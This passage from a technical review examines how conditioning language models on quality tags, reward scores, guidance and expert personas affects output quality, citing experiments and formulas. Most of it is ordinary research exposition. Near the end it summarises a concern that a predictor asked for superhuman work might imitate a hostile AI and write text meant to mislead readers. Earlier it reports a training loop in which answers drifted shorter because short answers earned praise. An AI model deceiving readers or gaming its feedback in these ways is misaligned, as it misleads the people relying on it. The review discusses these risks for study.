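| Payment above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Payment above 0.95 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% | 0.507 |
| Payment above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 separates the special arm from the others better than faithful labels do, and the gain is more than twice as large. At 0.99, the reliable arm almost never qualifies, while the erratic ones sometimes do, so conditioning makes the average payment worse than no conditioning at all. Russo's general formula expresses the trade-off:

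gain with the proxy / gain with faithful labels = √(I_proxy / I) × correlation

A proxy score helps if it sharpens the differences between actions, which raises its action-influence, and if the actions it favors lead to real success. The correlation measures the second condition, and the proxy does harm when the correlation turns negative.

Whatever a model can't foresee about its own answer has the same effect as luck, even though in principle luck plays no part in the reward once the model has chosen its tokens. Suppose a short, clever proof usually fails but earns the top score when it works, while a long, routine proof reliably earns a good score. A request for the top score then favors the clever approach, even if the model can't tell at the outset whether it will work.

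### Errors in the score

Even a score that is right on average becomes less reliable at the top. Let q be the true quality of a text, with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. The scorer reports s = q + e, where the error e is independent of q and normal with mean 0 and variance σ². By Bayes' rule,

p(q | s) ∝ exp(−q²/2) × exp(−(s − q)² / 2σ²)

Collecting the terms in q shows that this is again a normal distribution, with mean

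E[q | s] = s / (1 + σ²)

High scores go partly to good texts and partly to texts that the scorer overrated, so a request for a high score selects for both. If the scorer's errors vary as much as quality does (σ = 1), a text with a score of 2 has an expected quality of only 1.

The next table shows the expected quality, in standard deviations above the average text, when exact conditioning selects a given top fraction by score.

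| Texts that qualify | Selection strength | Perfect score | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 bit | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 1.75 | 1.24 | 0.78 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 2.67 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 3.37 | 2.38 | 1.51 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 3.96 | 2.80 | 1.77 |

Noise lowers every gain by the same proportion, so a stricter request still helps. But texts of exceptional quality are rare in a normal distribution, so each further bit of selection adds less than the one before it, and gains level off even with a perfect score.

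Rare large errors are more dangerous than frequent small ones. Suppose a scorer measures quality perfectly, except that a quirk adds 10 points to one text in 1,000, whatever its quality. Among texts that score above 2, only 4% have the quirk, and the average quality is 2.27. Among those above 3, 43% have it, and the average falls to 1.89. Among those above 4, 97% have it, and the average is 0.13, barely better than picking texts at random.

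Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. If such errors are independent of quality, and extreme quality is sufficiently rarer than extreme error, then the expected quality of texts that score above a threshold returns to the average for all texts as the threshold rises. This happens because nearly every extreme score comes from a huge error. If the error has thin enough tails, as a normal distribution does, and quality has no upper limit, then expected quality keeps rising with the threshold.

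To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models of the kind used in post-training. When they scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the rewards were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, and the best one they found scored only 1.9 points above the chat model's average. The chat model would have produced it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, so conditioning on a high reward would practically never lead to such a sequence.

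These results suggest that the gain is unlikely to disappear entirely with those two scorers, but they don't rule out smaller losses. Kwa and colleagues note that thin-tailed rewards suggest thin-tailed errors but don't prove them, and that real errors are probably not independent of quality. For instance, a judge that overrates long-winded answers makes its largest errors on one kind of bad text. Scores from 1 to 5 can't strictly have heavy tails, but a small share of bad documents in the top class has a similar effect when good ones are even rarer.

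### What the training data have to contain

A request for a high score also needs enough examples to learn from. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, studied this for models such as Decision Transformer, which take the desired total reward, or return, as an input. For a model with unlimited data, they prove that

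requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here α is the coverage of the request, the probability that the recorded behavior earns exactly the requested return from the starting situation. H is the number of steps, and ε is the largest chance that any step does not have its usual result. The formula also requires that the requested return drop after each step by the reward just earned. An unpredictable environment can worsen the result more when the requested return is rarer.

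For text, ε is zero, so a model with unlimited data achieves any return that appears in the data, however rarely. With limited data, coverage matters again. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on the additional loss from imperfect learning is proportional to 1/α, so for the same average prediction error, the bound is ten times as large for a tag value that is ten times rarer.

They also give an example in which only the recorded players' choices are random, and conditioning still needs an enormous dataset. The first move leads to one of two routes. On the better route, good moves earn 1 point each, but the players make them only 10% of the time. On the worse route, good moves earn half a point each, and the players make them half of the time. Scoring 3 points takes three good moves on the better route, with a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001, or six on the worse one, with a probability of 0.5⁶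 ≈ 0.016. Conditioning on 3 points therefore favors the worse route by about 16 to 1.

A game's total identifies the better route only if the worse route cannot reach that total. In games of H steps, fewer than one in 10^(H/2) reaches such a total, which for 20 steps is fewer than one in ten billion. A reinforcement learning method that evaluates each move separately avoids this problem because it needs examples of good individual moves, not of whole games in which every move was good.

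The classical method also can't do better than the best run in its data. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that it can only request a return that some recorded run achieved, and that it then follows that run's rewards to the end. In their example, three recorded runs of three steps each earn 80, 81 and 75 points. The classical method requests 81 and repeats the second run, although following that run's first action with two actions from another run would earn more.

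They address this by changing the request at every step to the best return that any recorded run achieved from the current situation onwards. They prove that the policy then does at least as well as the classical method under any valid request, and it can combine the best parts of different runs.

This remedy has little direct use for text, because the situation is the whole text so far, and two documents share a situation only until their first difference. But the best-run limit is less strict for a language model than for a table of recorded moves, because a network generalises between similar texts. It may combine a method from one document with careful checking learned from another. The theory doesn't settle whether this will happen, so a developer can't count on a "high" tag to produce work better than the best work that carried the tag in training.

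### Generating, scoring and training again

Getting past this limit requires better data, which Quark produces by repeatedly training the model on its own scored samples. If each round selects the best tenth of the current outputs and the model learns to reproduce them, after three rounds it produces outputs that were originally one in 1,000. Collecting those directly from the original model would take about 1,000 samples for each usable example, while each round of the loop takes about ten.

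Repetition also reduces the loss from imperfect learning. In the ten-step example, a model that halves its mistakes in every round raises its success rate from 20% to 46%, 68% and then 83%. With Russo's two arms, however, even exact conditioning needs about 230 rounds before it chooses the better arm 99% of the time.

Some of the best evidence for the loop comes from robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a model built by the company Physical Intelligence that takes camera images and a written instruction and controls two robot arms. Each round has three parts:

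1. The robot attempts a task many times, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict from the images how many steps remain until success, with a heavy penalty for failure.
3. The developers use these predictions to judge whether each action improved the robot's prospects by more than a set threshold. They put "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" before the action in the training data, and train the model on everything.

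At inference, the prompt includes the positive tag. Because the tag describes a single action rather than the whole attempt, the model doesn't have to infer which of many actions led to success. The second network also averages over many attempts, so a poor action that happened to precede a success is less likely to get a positive tag.

Amin and colleagues compared the final model with one that had already trained with these tags and then on demonstrations of the task, but had no practice of its own. On folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Results for individual rounds show how the gains built up:

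| Task | Data collected in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts without human corrections | 50% more successes per hour, with a success rate above 90% after the first round |
| Assembling boxes | 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them | Successes per hour fell after the first round, then reached twice the starting level |
| Folding a shirt with the collar facing up | 600 attempts without corrections | 97% success from a starting position that had often caused failure |

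On the T-shirts and shorts task, models trained on the same data with either advantage-weighted regression or PPO, the reinforcement learning method that Quark had matched, had far fewer successes per hour than the tagged model. This is good evidence that the tags made better use of the data, although it comes from one task, and PPO normally learns from new attempts by the model being trained rather than from a fixed dataset.

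Luo and colleagues applied a similar loop to a language model, with written feedback as the tag. They had a 7-billion-parameter base model answer each mathematics problem eight times, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, wrote a short critique of each. They put each critique before the problem and trained the model to produce the answer that had received it. In the second stage, the model answered new batches of problems with a positive critique in the prompt, GPT-5-nano critiqued the results, and training continued on the new answers and critiques.

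| Training | Average on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Base model | 27.0 |
| Correct answers only | 30.4 |
| Critiques as tags, without the loop | 28.8 |
| Critiques as tags, with the loop | 38.7 |
| GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method | 38.4 |

A single round of tagging added 1.8 points, less than training on the correct answers did, and the loop added almost ten. The difference between the loop and GRPO is too small to matter, especially because the reported run used a batch setting that scored 3.4 points higher than Luo and colleagues' default.

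The model responded to its tags, even though the gain from the first stage was small. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it scored 68.5% with a positive critique in the prompt and 17.1% with a negative one, while the base model scored 63.8%. Relative to the base model, the positive critique raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.2, while the negative one lowered them by a factor of 8.5. A model can get an answer wrong by making any mistake it has learned, but to get more answers right it has to find solutions it usually misses.

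Russo's analysis suggests why the loop and GRPO reach such similar results. If a model trains only on its successful samples and draws new ones after every update, each update points in the same direction as an update from REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. Conditioning on success with frequent new samples is therefore a form of reinforcement learning and should bring similar gains.

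Three rounds of the loop that each select the best tenth apply ten bits of selection to the same score, and more rounds don't make that score more accurate. When Luo and colleagues included praise for concise answers among the requested critiques, answers became shorter each round and training became unstable. They suspect that short answers earned the praise, which taught the model to write even shorter ones. Leaving out critiques about length solved the problem. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, also warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even wrong ones.

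The loop also still needs an occasional success. Russo warns that progress can stall because conditioning never forces the model to try something new. Amin and colleagues say their robots depended on random variation and human corrections to discover new solutions. An operator could take over the controls and demonstrate a move the robot had never made, but in Luo and colleagues' loop every answer had to come from the model.

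## Asking for more quality than the training data contain

Generating and scoring new data is expensive, so a user may prefer to leave the model as it is and ask it for higher quality. The user can request a value that is rare in the training data, such as a top label that only 3% of documents carry, which the model has learned from at least a few examples. The user can also request a value that never occurs there, such as a score of 9 from a model trained on scores from 1 to 5. A third option, called guidance, is to request an ordinary value and amplify its effect during sampling, which exaggerates whatever the model has learned about that value.

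A value can also be common in general but missing in the situation at hand. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model to write molecules as strings of characters, each preceded by a list of chemical properties. When they requested the properties of real molecules, the generated molecules had over 95% of those properties on average. They then set 24 goals that a medicinal chemist might have, worked out which properties would best serve each goal, and requested those properties.

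Peysakhovich and Berman scored the results on a scale where 0 is the model's average with no request and 1 is the score for output with the requested properties. The mean was 0.73. But for one goal, which combined a high rating for drug-likeness with low solubility in fat, the score was −0.14, worse than making no request at all. They attribute such failures to pairs of properties that normally rise together, so the training data rarely contain examples with one high and the other low. A "high" tag could fail in the same way on a subject where all the training documents were poor, even if there were many good documents on other subjects.

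### Words and numbers

A quality scale made of words ends at its highest label. If the developer gave each level its own special token, there is no token for a higher level. If the tags are ordinary words, a user can type "[very high]", but no training document carried that label, so the model can rely only on what it learned about "very" from other text.

A number has no such limit. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, a forum post about software for adding reward scores to the prompts of existing language models, describes the usual method. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training.) A learned linear function turns the score R into a vector of the same size as a token's:

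e(R) = R × w + b

Training adjusts the vectors w and b. Even if the training scores ranged from 0 to 1, a user can enter 2, and the function returns a vector further along the same line.

The training data do not determine what the model does with that vector. Suppose f(R) is the log odds that the model gives to some token when the score is R. For any number k, the function

f(R) + k × max(0, R − 1)

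makes the same predictions at every score from 0 to 1, and therefore has exactly the same training loss. At R = 2 it differs from f by k, which can be anything. This is a realistic alternative, because many neural networks are built from units that compute max(0, ·). A trained network may well continue a trend a little way past its data, but no training example penalises it if it doesn't.

A number written out as text, as in "Quality Score: 9", falls in between. The model has learned from ordinary text that 9 is more than 5, but it has probably also learned that a score of 9 out of 5 is a mistake or a joke.

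The forum post raises the question of whether a language model trained with a maximum reward of 1 would do better if asked for 2, and credits the idea to Korbak, but reports no result. Researchers have measured the effect of requesting values not seen in training in return-conditioned agents, which play video games or control simulated robots. These agents are much smaller than language models and receive a reward after each action, so the results are only indirect evidence about language models.

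### Requested and achieved returns

Chen and colleagues tested whether Decision Transformer achieves the return requested in its input by varying the requested return over a wide range and plotting it against the return achieved. The two were strongly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly on some, including the video game Pong and two simulated walking robots. On Seaquest, another video game, Chen and colleagues also requested higher returns than any in the training data, and they count the result as evidence that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

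Their main results are less encouraging. For two of the four video games, they requested roughly the highest return in the data, and for the other two, about five times that. The next table compares the scores with those of a model that imitates the data without a return input. Scores are scaled so that a professional player would get 100.

| Game | Requested return, relative to the best in the data | Decision Transformer | Imitation without a return |
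|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | About 1× | 267.5 | 138.9 |
| Pong | About 1× | 106.1 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | About 5× | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Qbert | About 5× | 15.4 | 17.3 |

The large gains came from requests within the range of the data. On Qbert, requesting five times the best return in the data did not produce that return. Because the games differ in difficulty, the comparison doesn't show that a smaller request would have worked better on Qbert. On one robot task, where the recorded runs were relatively poor, Chen and colleagues got better results by requesting half of an expert's return than by requesting all of it.

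Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, systematically tested how Decision Transformer and RvS respond to such requests. RvS is a simpler network that receives only the current state and the average reward it should earn per remaining step. On data from a simulated two-legged walker, the return that RvS achieved followed the request up to about the best recorded return. Beyond that, its performance held up if many of the recorded runs were good but dropped quickly if most were poor. Decision Transformer's performance stayed level on all the walker datasets.

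One suspected reason for Decision Transformer's stability is that it can ignore a request for an implausible return. It receives the return and the state as separate tokens, so its attention layers can give the return little weight. In a test of this explanation, merging the two into a single token made the return much harder to ignore. The model then followed the request more closely, but its performance deteriorated quickly once the request left the range of the data. A model that holds up under an impossible request may therefore be disregarding it. Language models also receive a tag as tokens separate from the rest of the text, so an extreme value might have no effect on them.

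Nguyen and colleagues then changed the training of RvS in two ways. They sampled the best runs more often. They also took the top 5% of runs, replaced the stated return with a number at or above the highest in the data, and trained the model to repeat the same actions. This gives the model examples of acting as in the best runs when the requested return is higher than any in the data. The next table gives results when the request was an expert's return, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

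| Task and data | RvS | RvS with both changes | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium runs | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| HalfCheetah, mostly poor runs | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 |
| Walker, mostly poor runs | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 |
| Hopper, mostly poor runs | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 |

RvS failed completely on one dataset, but on another it scored far above Decision Transformer for the same kind of request. The ability to ignore the return protects a model from collapse but doesn't make it good at the task. The changes brought RvS up to roughly the level of its best runs. Nguyen and colleagues found that unmodified RvS did best when asked for either 0.8 or 1.0 times the highest recorded return, depending on the dataset. A user who can't test several values therefore risks little by requesting a return at or just below the highest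 in the data.

### Letting the model choose a plausible request

A developer can have the model predict which values are realistic and then favour the high ones, instead of fixing one value. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small problem. They trained a model only on random walks through a network of 20 points, then had it find short paths. The model predicted how long the remaining path was likely to be, and a formula shifted its prediction towards shorter lengths. The resulting paths were close to the shortest possible. In 15.8% of cases the path did not occur in any single training walk, so the model must have joined parts of different walks.

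Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, applied the idea to 41 Atari video games with a single model of 200 million parameters. Their returns are tokens for whole numbers from −20 to 100, so the model has no way to receive a larger request. At each step, the model looks at the screen and predicts a distribution over the return it will earn from there. The program draws a return R with a probability proportional to

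P(R | screen and history) × exp(κ × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

and the model then chooses an action to match. R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest possible returns, and κ, which they set to 10, controls how strongly the draw favours high values.

Suppose the bounds are −20 and 100, and the choice is between returns of 20 and 80. The exponential factor multiplies the odds of 80 over 20 by e⁵, or about 148. If the model gives 20 a probability of 10% and 80 a probability of 1%, the program chooses 80 about 94% of the time. If the model instead gives 80 a probability of one in a million, the program chooses 20 almost every time. The request thus adapts to what is possible in the current situation, much like the step-by-step requests of Liu and colleagues.

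Lee and colleagues' model averaged 126% of human performance over the middle half of the games, compared with 101% for its training data. It beat a model trained by plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games. In several games, its three best attempts also scored well above the best game in the training data. The team had the resources for only one full training run, so the results for single games are uncertain, but the overall advantage over imitation is large. The model exceeded its data by repeatedly making requests that were plausible under its own predictions.

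A language model could use the same procedure if it learned to predict the tag from the prompt. It would then generate a high target score for an easy exercise and, for one beyond its ability, a modest score that still occurs in the training examples.

### How guidance works

Guidance leaves the tag value alone and exaggerates what it does. The model makes two predictions for each token, one with the tag and one without, and the sampling program combines them:

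log p_γ(x) = log p(x) + γ × [log p(x | tag) − log p(x)] − log Z

Here x is a possible next token, all probabilities depend on the text so far, and Z makes the new probabilities sum to one. With γ = 0 the tag has no effect, with γ = 1 this is ordinary conditioning, and a larger γ shifts the probabilities further in the direction the tag already moves them. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted the method from image generation to the prompts of language models. Guidance needs two predictions per token, which nearly doubles the computation. With tags, it also needs a model trained on some untagged text.

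Suppose the next token has three possible values, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001 without the tag, and 0.75, 0.246 and 0.004 with it. The tag multiplies the first probability by 1.25, the second by 0.62 and the third by 4. Guidance raises these factors to the power γ.

| γ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 75% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
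| 3 | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| 6 | 36% | 0.3% | 64% |

Moderate guidance makes the sensible token more likely. At γ = 6, the model mostly writes a token that was very unlikely both with and without the tag. With still stronger guidance, the model picks the token whose probability the tag raises by the largest factor, however unlikely that token was.

Bayes' rule shows what the user is asking for. The ratio p(x | tag) / p(x) equals p(tag | x) / p(tag), so

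p_γ(x) ∝ p(x) × p(tag | x)^γ

This is the distribution that would result if γ independent raters with the same standards all had to award the tag. But there is only one rater, and guidance raises its mistakes to the same power as its sound judgments. Guidance also amplifies the model's own errors, which matter most for rare tokens. An error of 0.001 in a token's probability would barely affect ordinary sampling, but with guidance it can largely determine what the model writes. If the tagged model had given the third token a probability of 0.003 instead of 0.004, its share at γ = 6 would be about 24%. At 0.005, it would be 87%.

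Sanchez and colleagues ranked the whole vocabulary at each step by how much the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France" raised each token's probability. Many of the top tokens were about dragons or landmarks. But after the word "flew", the top three were "ukong", "skelet" and "rum", which make no sense there.

Guidance amplifies Russo's ratio Q/V, which assumes that the ordinary model will write the rest of the text. When guidance also applies to every later token, the ratio no longer describes how the text is actually generated, and the mismatch grows with γ.

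### Where stronger guidance stops helping

Sanchez and colleagues tested several strengths on HumanEval. The next table shows their results for a code model with 350 million parameters, with the programming problem itself as the condition.

| γ | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.0% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 18.1% | 20.1% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 17.3% | 18.9% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
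| 1.75 | 10.3% | 16.0% | 18.2% |
| 2.0 | 8.6% | 14.6% | 17.6% |

The success rate of single attempts peaked at γ = 1.1, but the gain of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. The decline in pass@100 is clearer and starts immediately. Sanchez and colleagues found many problems that the model solved occasionally without guidance but never with it. Guidance narrows the range of outputs, so someone who can generate and test many programs does better without it.

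The best strength was higher on other tasks. For a chatbot, they contrasted an instruction to answer in a certain manner, such as sadly, with the chatbot's default instruction. In 611 votes by 71 people, guidance at γ = 3 did best, with 75% preferring its answers for following the instruction. The answers stayed as relevant to the user's question as before, but relevance declined from γ = 4. On GSM8K word problems, low strengths improved accuracy. At high strengths, the models still finished with a properly formatted answer, but more answers were wrong.

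Strong guidance thus made the content of answers worse while their form stayed good. A test that checks only form would not detect the decline.

Guidance can also help a post-trained model. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tests whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct follows its system message. Between γ = 1 and γ = 1.5, the model's score on a test with distractors rose from 63.3 to 78.2. Its score on a test of instruction following rose from 66.6 to 75.3 by γ = 1.2 and then levelled off, and its score on a third test hardly changed. These tests use explicit instructions that the model can evidently carry out but sometimes fails to follow, whereas it may be unable to fulfil a request for higher quality.

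*Commitment Before Realization* (2026) measured how the strength of guidance affects fluency. It covers masked diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. The models were guided towards attributes such as sentiment and length with a weight w, where w = 0 means no guidance. On all seven tasks, perplexity under GPT-2 was lowest at w = 0.5. For sentiment, it fell from 84 without guidance to 31, so weak guidance made the text more fluent. At w = 4, perplexity was between 3.6 and 11.2 times its minimum. On most tasks, the share of outputs with the requested attribute also fell at high weights, because the model overshot the target.

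Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, used guidance with a simple quality label. Their agents produce an action by starting from random noise and moving it, step by step, in a direction that a network predicts. In training, each action carries a label for good or bad, which they drop 10% of the time. When the agent acts, it combines the two predicted directions as

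(1 − w) × direction without a label + w × direction with the label "good"

Raising w increases expected reward but moves the model further from the recorded behaviour. A user can change w without retraining, unlike the similar setting in advantage-weighted regression. Frans and colleagues report that tuning w also led to a higher maximum performance.

Peysakhovich and Berman guided their molecule model with a reward function instead of a single tag. They took up to 64 sets of properties from real molecules, compared the model's prediction under each set with its prediction under none, and averaged the differences, weighting each difference by how far that set's reward was above or below the mean. Reward increased somewhat from γ = 1 to γ = 2 and then stayed the same up to γ = 8.

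One likely reason is that, after applying guidance, the program could choose only among the unguided model's most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 95%. In the example with three tokens, the first two cover 99.9%, so this rule would remove the third. At γ = 6 the model would then choose the first token 99% of the time instead of shifting toward the strange one. More guidance soon has no further effect, because it can only reorder tokens that were already probable without it. The rule also excludes rare tokens that happen to be right, such as an unusual first step in a proof, so it limits the possible gain as well as the damage.

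Guidance with 64 sets of properties reached a mean reward of 0.56, while requesting the ideal properties directly reached 0.73. Guidance did better on only four of the 24 goals, including the one where the direct request scored −0.14 and guidance scored 0.59. Peysakhovich and Berman conclude that a direct request is hard to beat when the best values are known and the training data cover them well.

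### What an impossible claim implies

A prompt in ordinary language can also describe higher quality than any text has, and the model then has to infer what kind of document would contain that description. Nardo (2023) argues in *The Waluigi Effect* that praising a character in the prompt helps only while the praise is believable. People who write that someone has an IQ of 9000 are usually writing fiction or joking, and they can't supply the answers such a mind would give. A good predictor of text would therefore continue with parody or a comic mistake.

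An example with invented numbers shows how this follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose answers are correct 60% of the time in serious texts and 10% of the time in fiction. If 90% of the texts that introduce a professor of mathematics are serious and the rest are fiction, a model prompted with that introduction answers correctly 55% of the time. If only 2% of the texts that mention an IQ of 9000 are serious, a model prompted with that claim answers correctly 11% of the time. The stronger claim leads to worse answers even though the model has lost no ability.

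The argument depends on what the claim accompanied in the training data, so it doesn't apply to a numerical tag that a developer added to every document, where nobody wrote "9000" as a joke. The other problem does apply to such a tag, because nothing in training determines the effect of that value. The rest of the prompt also matters. If the claim appears above a plain exam paper, a joke is less likely, and the model may ignore the IQ. The argument is also weaker for post-trained assistants, which may treat the claim as an instruction to try hard.

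Hubinger and colleagues raise a different concern about requests for work that is better than any human's. A powerful predictor may assign the highest probability to such a text having been written by an AI. Suppose that advanced AI systems write 1% of the texts in some field, and that one AI text in 10 reaches a certain standard but only one human text in 1,000 does. A text at that standard then has an even chance of coming from an AI. If one AI text in 20 reaches a stricter standard and only one human text in a million does, the chance is 99.8%. These numbers are also invented, but the chance rises whenever a stricter standard reduces the number of qualifying human texts by a larger factor than the number of qualifying AI texts.

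They worry that a predictor making this inference would imitate an AI system whose aims nobody has specified. If it assigned a high probability to that system being hostile, it might produce text meant to mislead readers. They suggest describing circumstances in which advanced AI is unlikely, such as an earlier date, and limiting how far a request exceeds human ability.

Like Nardo's, this argument is about an ideal predictor and is not an experimental result. One reply is that a model can't imitate an author more capable than itself just by inferring that the author exists. A weaker model that infers an AI wrote the text will produce text like the AI text it was trained on, which is mostly ordinary chatbot output. Another reply is that AI authorship does not by itself make text harmful or bad. In most of Cui and colleagues' runs, the tagged mathematics was synthetic, so a quality label already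 indicated that a language model had written the text, and the label still improved the answers. Neither reply removes the concern for a future model that can predict systems more capable than any human.

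## Telling a model that it is an expert or that its answer is highly rated

People do describe themselves as professors of mathematics, though nobody seriously claims an IQ of 9000. A user can put "professor of mathematics" in any language model's prompt without training the model, and the description then works as a quality tag even though no developer wrote it.

### What a claim of expertise selects

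A prompt can make a claim about the author or about the answer. "Written by a senior engineer" is indirect evidence that a program works. Senior engineers make fewer mistakes than beginners, but they also work on different problems, use more jargon and write longer programs. "Here is the correct solution" refers to the answer and probably appears most often in answer keys and tutorials. A model conditioned on either phrase will reproduce everything that usually goes with it, including the senior engineer's jargon and longer programs.

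The gain from an expert prompt should be larger in a base model than in a post-trained one. Suppose experts answer some kind of question correctly 90% of the time and everyone else 40%, and experts wrote 20% of the answers in the training data. A base model is then right 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% of the time. If an expert prompt multiplies the odds that the author is an expert by 16, the experts' share rises from 20% to 80%, and the model's success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

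Post-training for good answers may already have raised that share to 80%. The same prompt then raises it to 98%, which improves the success rate from 80% to 89%, a gain of 9 points instead of 30. The gain would be smaller still if post-training had already used the same evidence that the prompt provides. But post-training also teaches a model to act out the role it is given, so the prompt could change the manner of the answer more while improving its accuracy less.

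### Early tests on base models

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, had two sizes of GPT-3 translate French into English. One of their prompts gave the French phrase and continued, "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". The next table compares this prompt with others by BLEU score, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a reference translation.

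| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Format from the original GPT-3 paper, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| The same format with ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:", the phrase, then "English:" | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Masterful translator | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The masterful translator prompt beat the original format by 11 and 14 points. Most of that gain was possible without claiming mastery, because the plain prompt with two language names came within 3 points of it on the smaller model and did slightly better on the larger one. Reynolds and McDonell noticed that many failures with the original format came from GPT-3 adding another French sentence, or printing blanks as if for a student to fill in, rather than from translating badly. Both of the better prompts made anything other than a translation an unlikely continuation. Testing the masterful translator prompt without the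 words "masterful" and "flawlessly" would have shown whether the praise added anything.

They recommend describing a situation where the desired qualities are normal. An instruction to be thorough and point out mistakes might lead a base model to write a comic dialogue in which one speaker calls everything wrong. A conversation between a teacher and a student implies the same qualities and is less likely to become a joke.

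*StarCoder* reports a larger gain from a prompt that describes the answer as correct. The model sometimes responded to a HumanEval problem with an empty function or a comment such as "Insert code here", so the developers tried several prefixes on all the problems. The successful one named the file "solutions/solution_1.py" and added the comment "Here is the correct implementation of the code exercise". It raised pass@1 from 33.6% to 40.8%, or about 12 more problems solved out of 164.

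The prefix may have worked mainly by getting the model to attempt the problem. If 17.6% of the original attempts were empty, and the prefix turned them into real attempts that succeeded as often as the others, the score would rise from 33.6% to 33.6% / (1 − 0.176) = 40.8%. The developers mention only "several" empty solutions, so this may not explain the whole gain. The file name could also have helped, since folders called "solutions" contain finished programs, while exercise folders often contain templates with gaps.

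The same prefix made almost no difference to StarCoderBase, which the developers had trained further on Python to make StarCoder. CodeGen-16B-Mono has no field for a file name, so they used only the comment, and the score dropped to 28.1%. A phrase that helps one base model can thus have no effect on another or lower its score.

Cui and colleagues' untagged Dolmino model gained about 3 points from the best of 50 written critiques. This is better evidence that a prompt can improve more than how often a model attempts an answer.

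### Accuracy on factual questions

In post-trained models, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) ran an unusually broad test of whether a role improves accuracy, described in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They selected 2,410 multiple-choice questions from 26 subjects in MMLU, and used nine models from four families: FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The 162 roles, or personas, included 112 occupations as well as relationships such as mother and boss. Each role appeared in four sentences:

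- "You are a lawyer."
- "Imagine you are a lawyer."
- "You are talking to a lawyer."
- "Imagine you are talking to a lawyer."

This makes about 1.56 million prompts for each model that received the full set. No role made the models significantly more accurate than the question alone did. Most had no significant effect, and some lowered accuracy. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters lost accuracy with more roles than the smaller models did, while none of the 162 roles significantly changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5 at either 7 or 72 billion parameters.

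Matching the role to the subject helped a little. Models given the role of a lawyer did better on law questions than models given the role of a doctor, but across all subjects the advantage was 0.4 percentage points, or about ten questions out of 2,410. Roles with common names and roles described in words similar to the question also did slightly better, though none of these features explained much of the variation.

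Accuracy rose considerably only when Zheng and colleagues picked the best of 162 roles for each question after seeing the results. Chance alone can produce such a gain. If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly with each role, at least one of the 162 roles will produce a correct answer 80% of the time. To get this gain in practice, a user would have to know in advance which role leads to the right answer.

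Zheng and colleagues tried several ways to predict the best role for a question. They chose the role whose description was most similar to the question, trained a classifier to identify the subject and then used the best role for that subject, and trained another classifier to predict the best role directly. Most methods did barely better than choosing a role at random, and on Qwen2.5 they did worse. The subject classifier was right 78% of the time, so the difficulty was not in recognising the subject.

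The experiment required models to reply with only the number of an option, so it couldn't test whether a role improves written reasoning. Later evaluations don't suggest that it missed a large benefit, though. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) review several of them in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* and describe the effects on benchmark accuracy as small, uneven between questions and hard to predict. One of these evaluations is *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton report from December 2025 whose subtitle states that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy.

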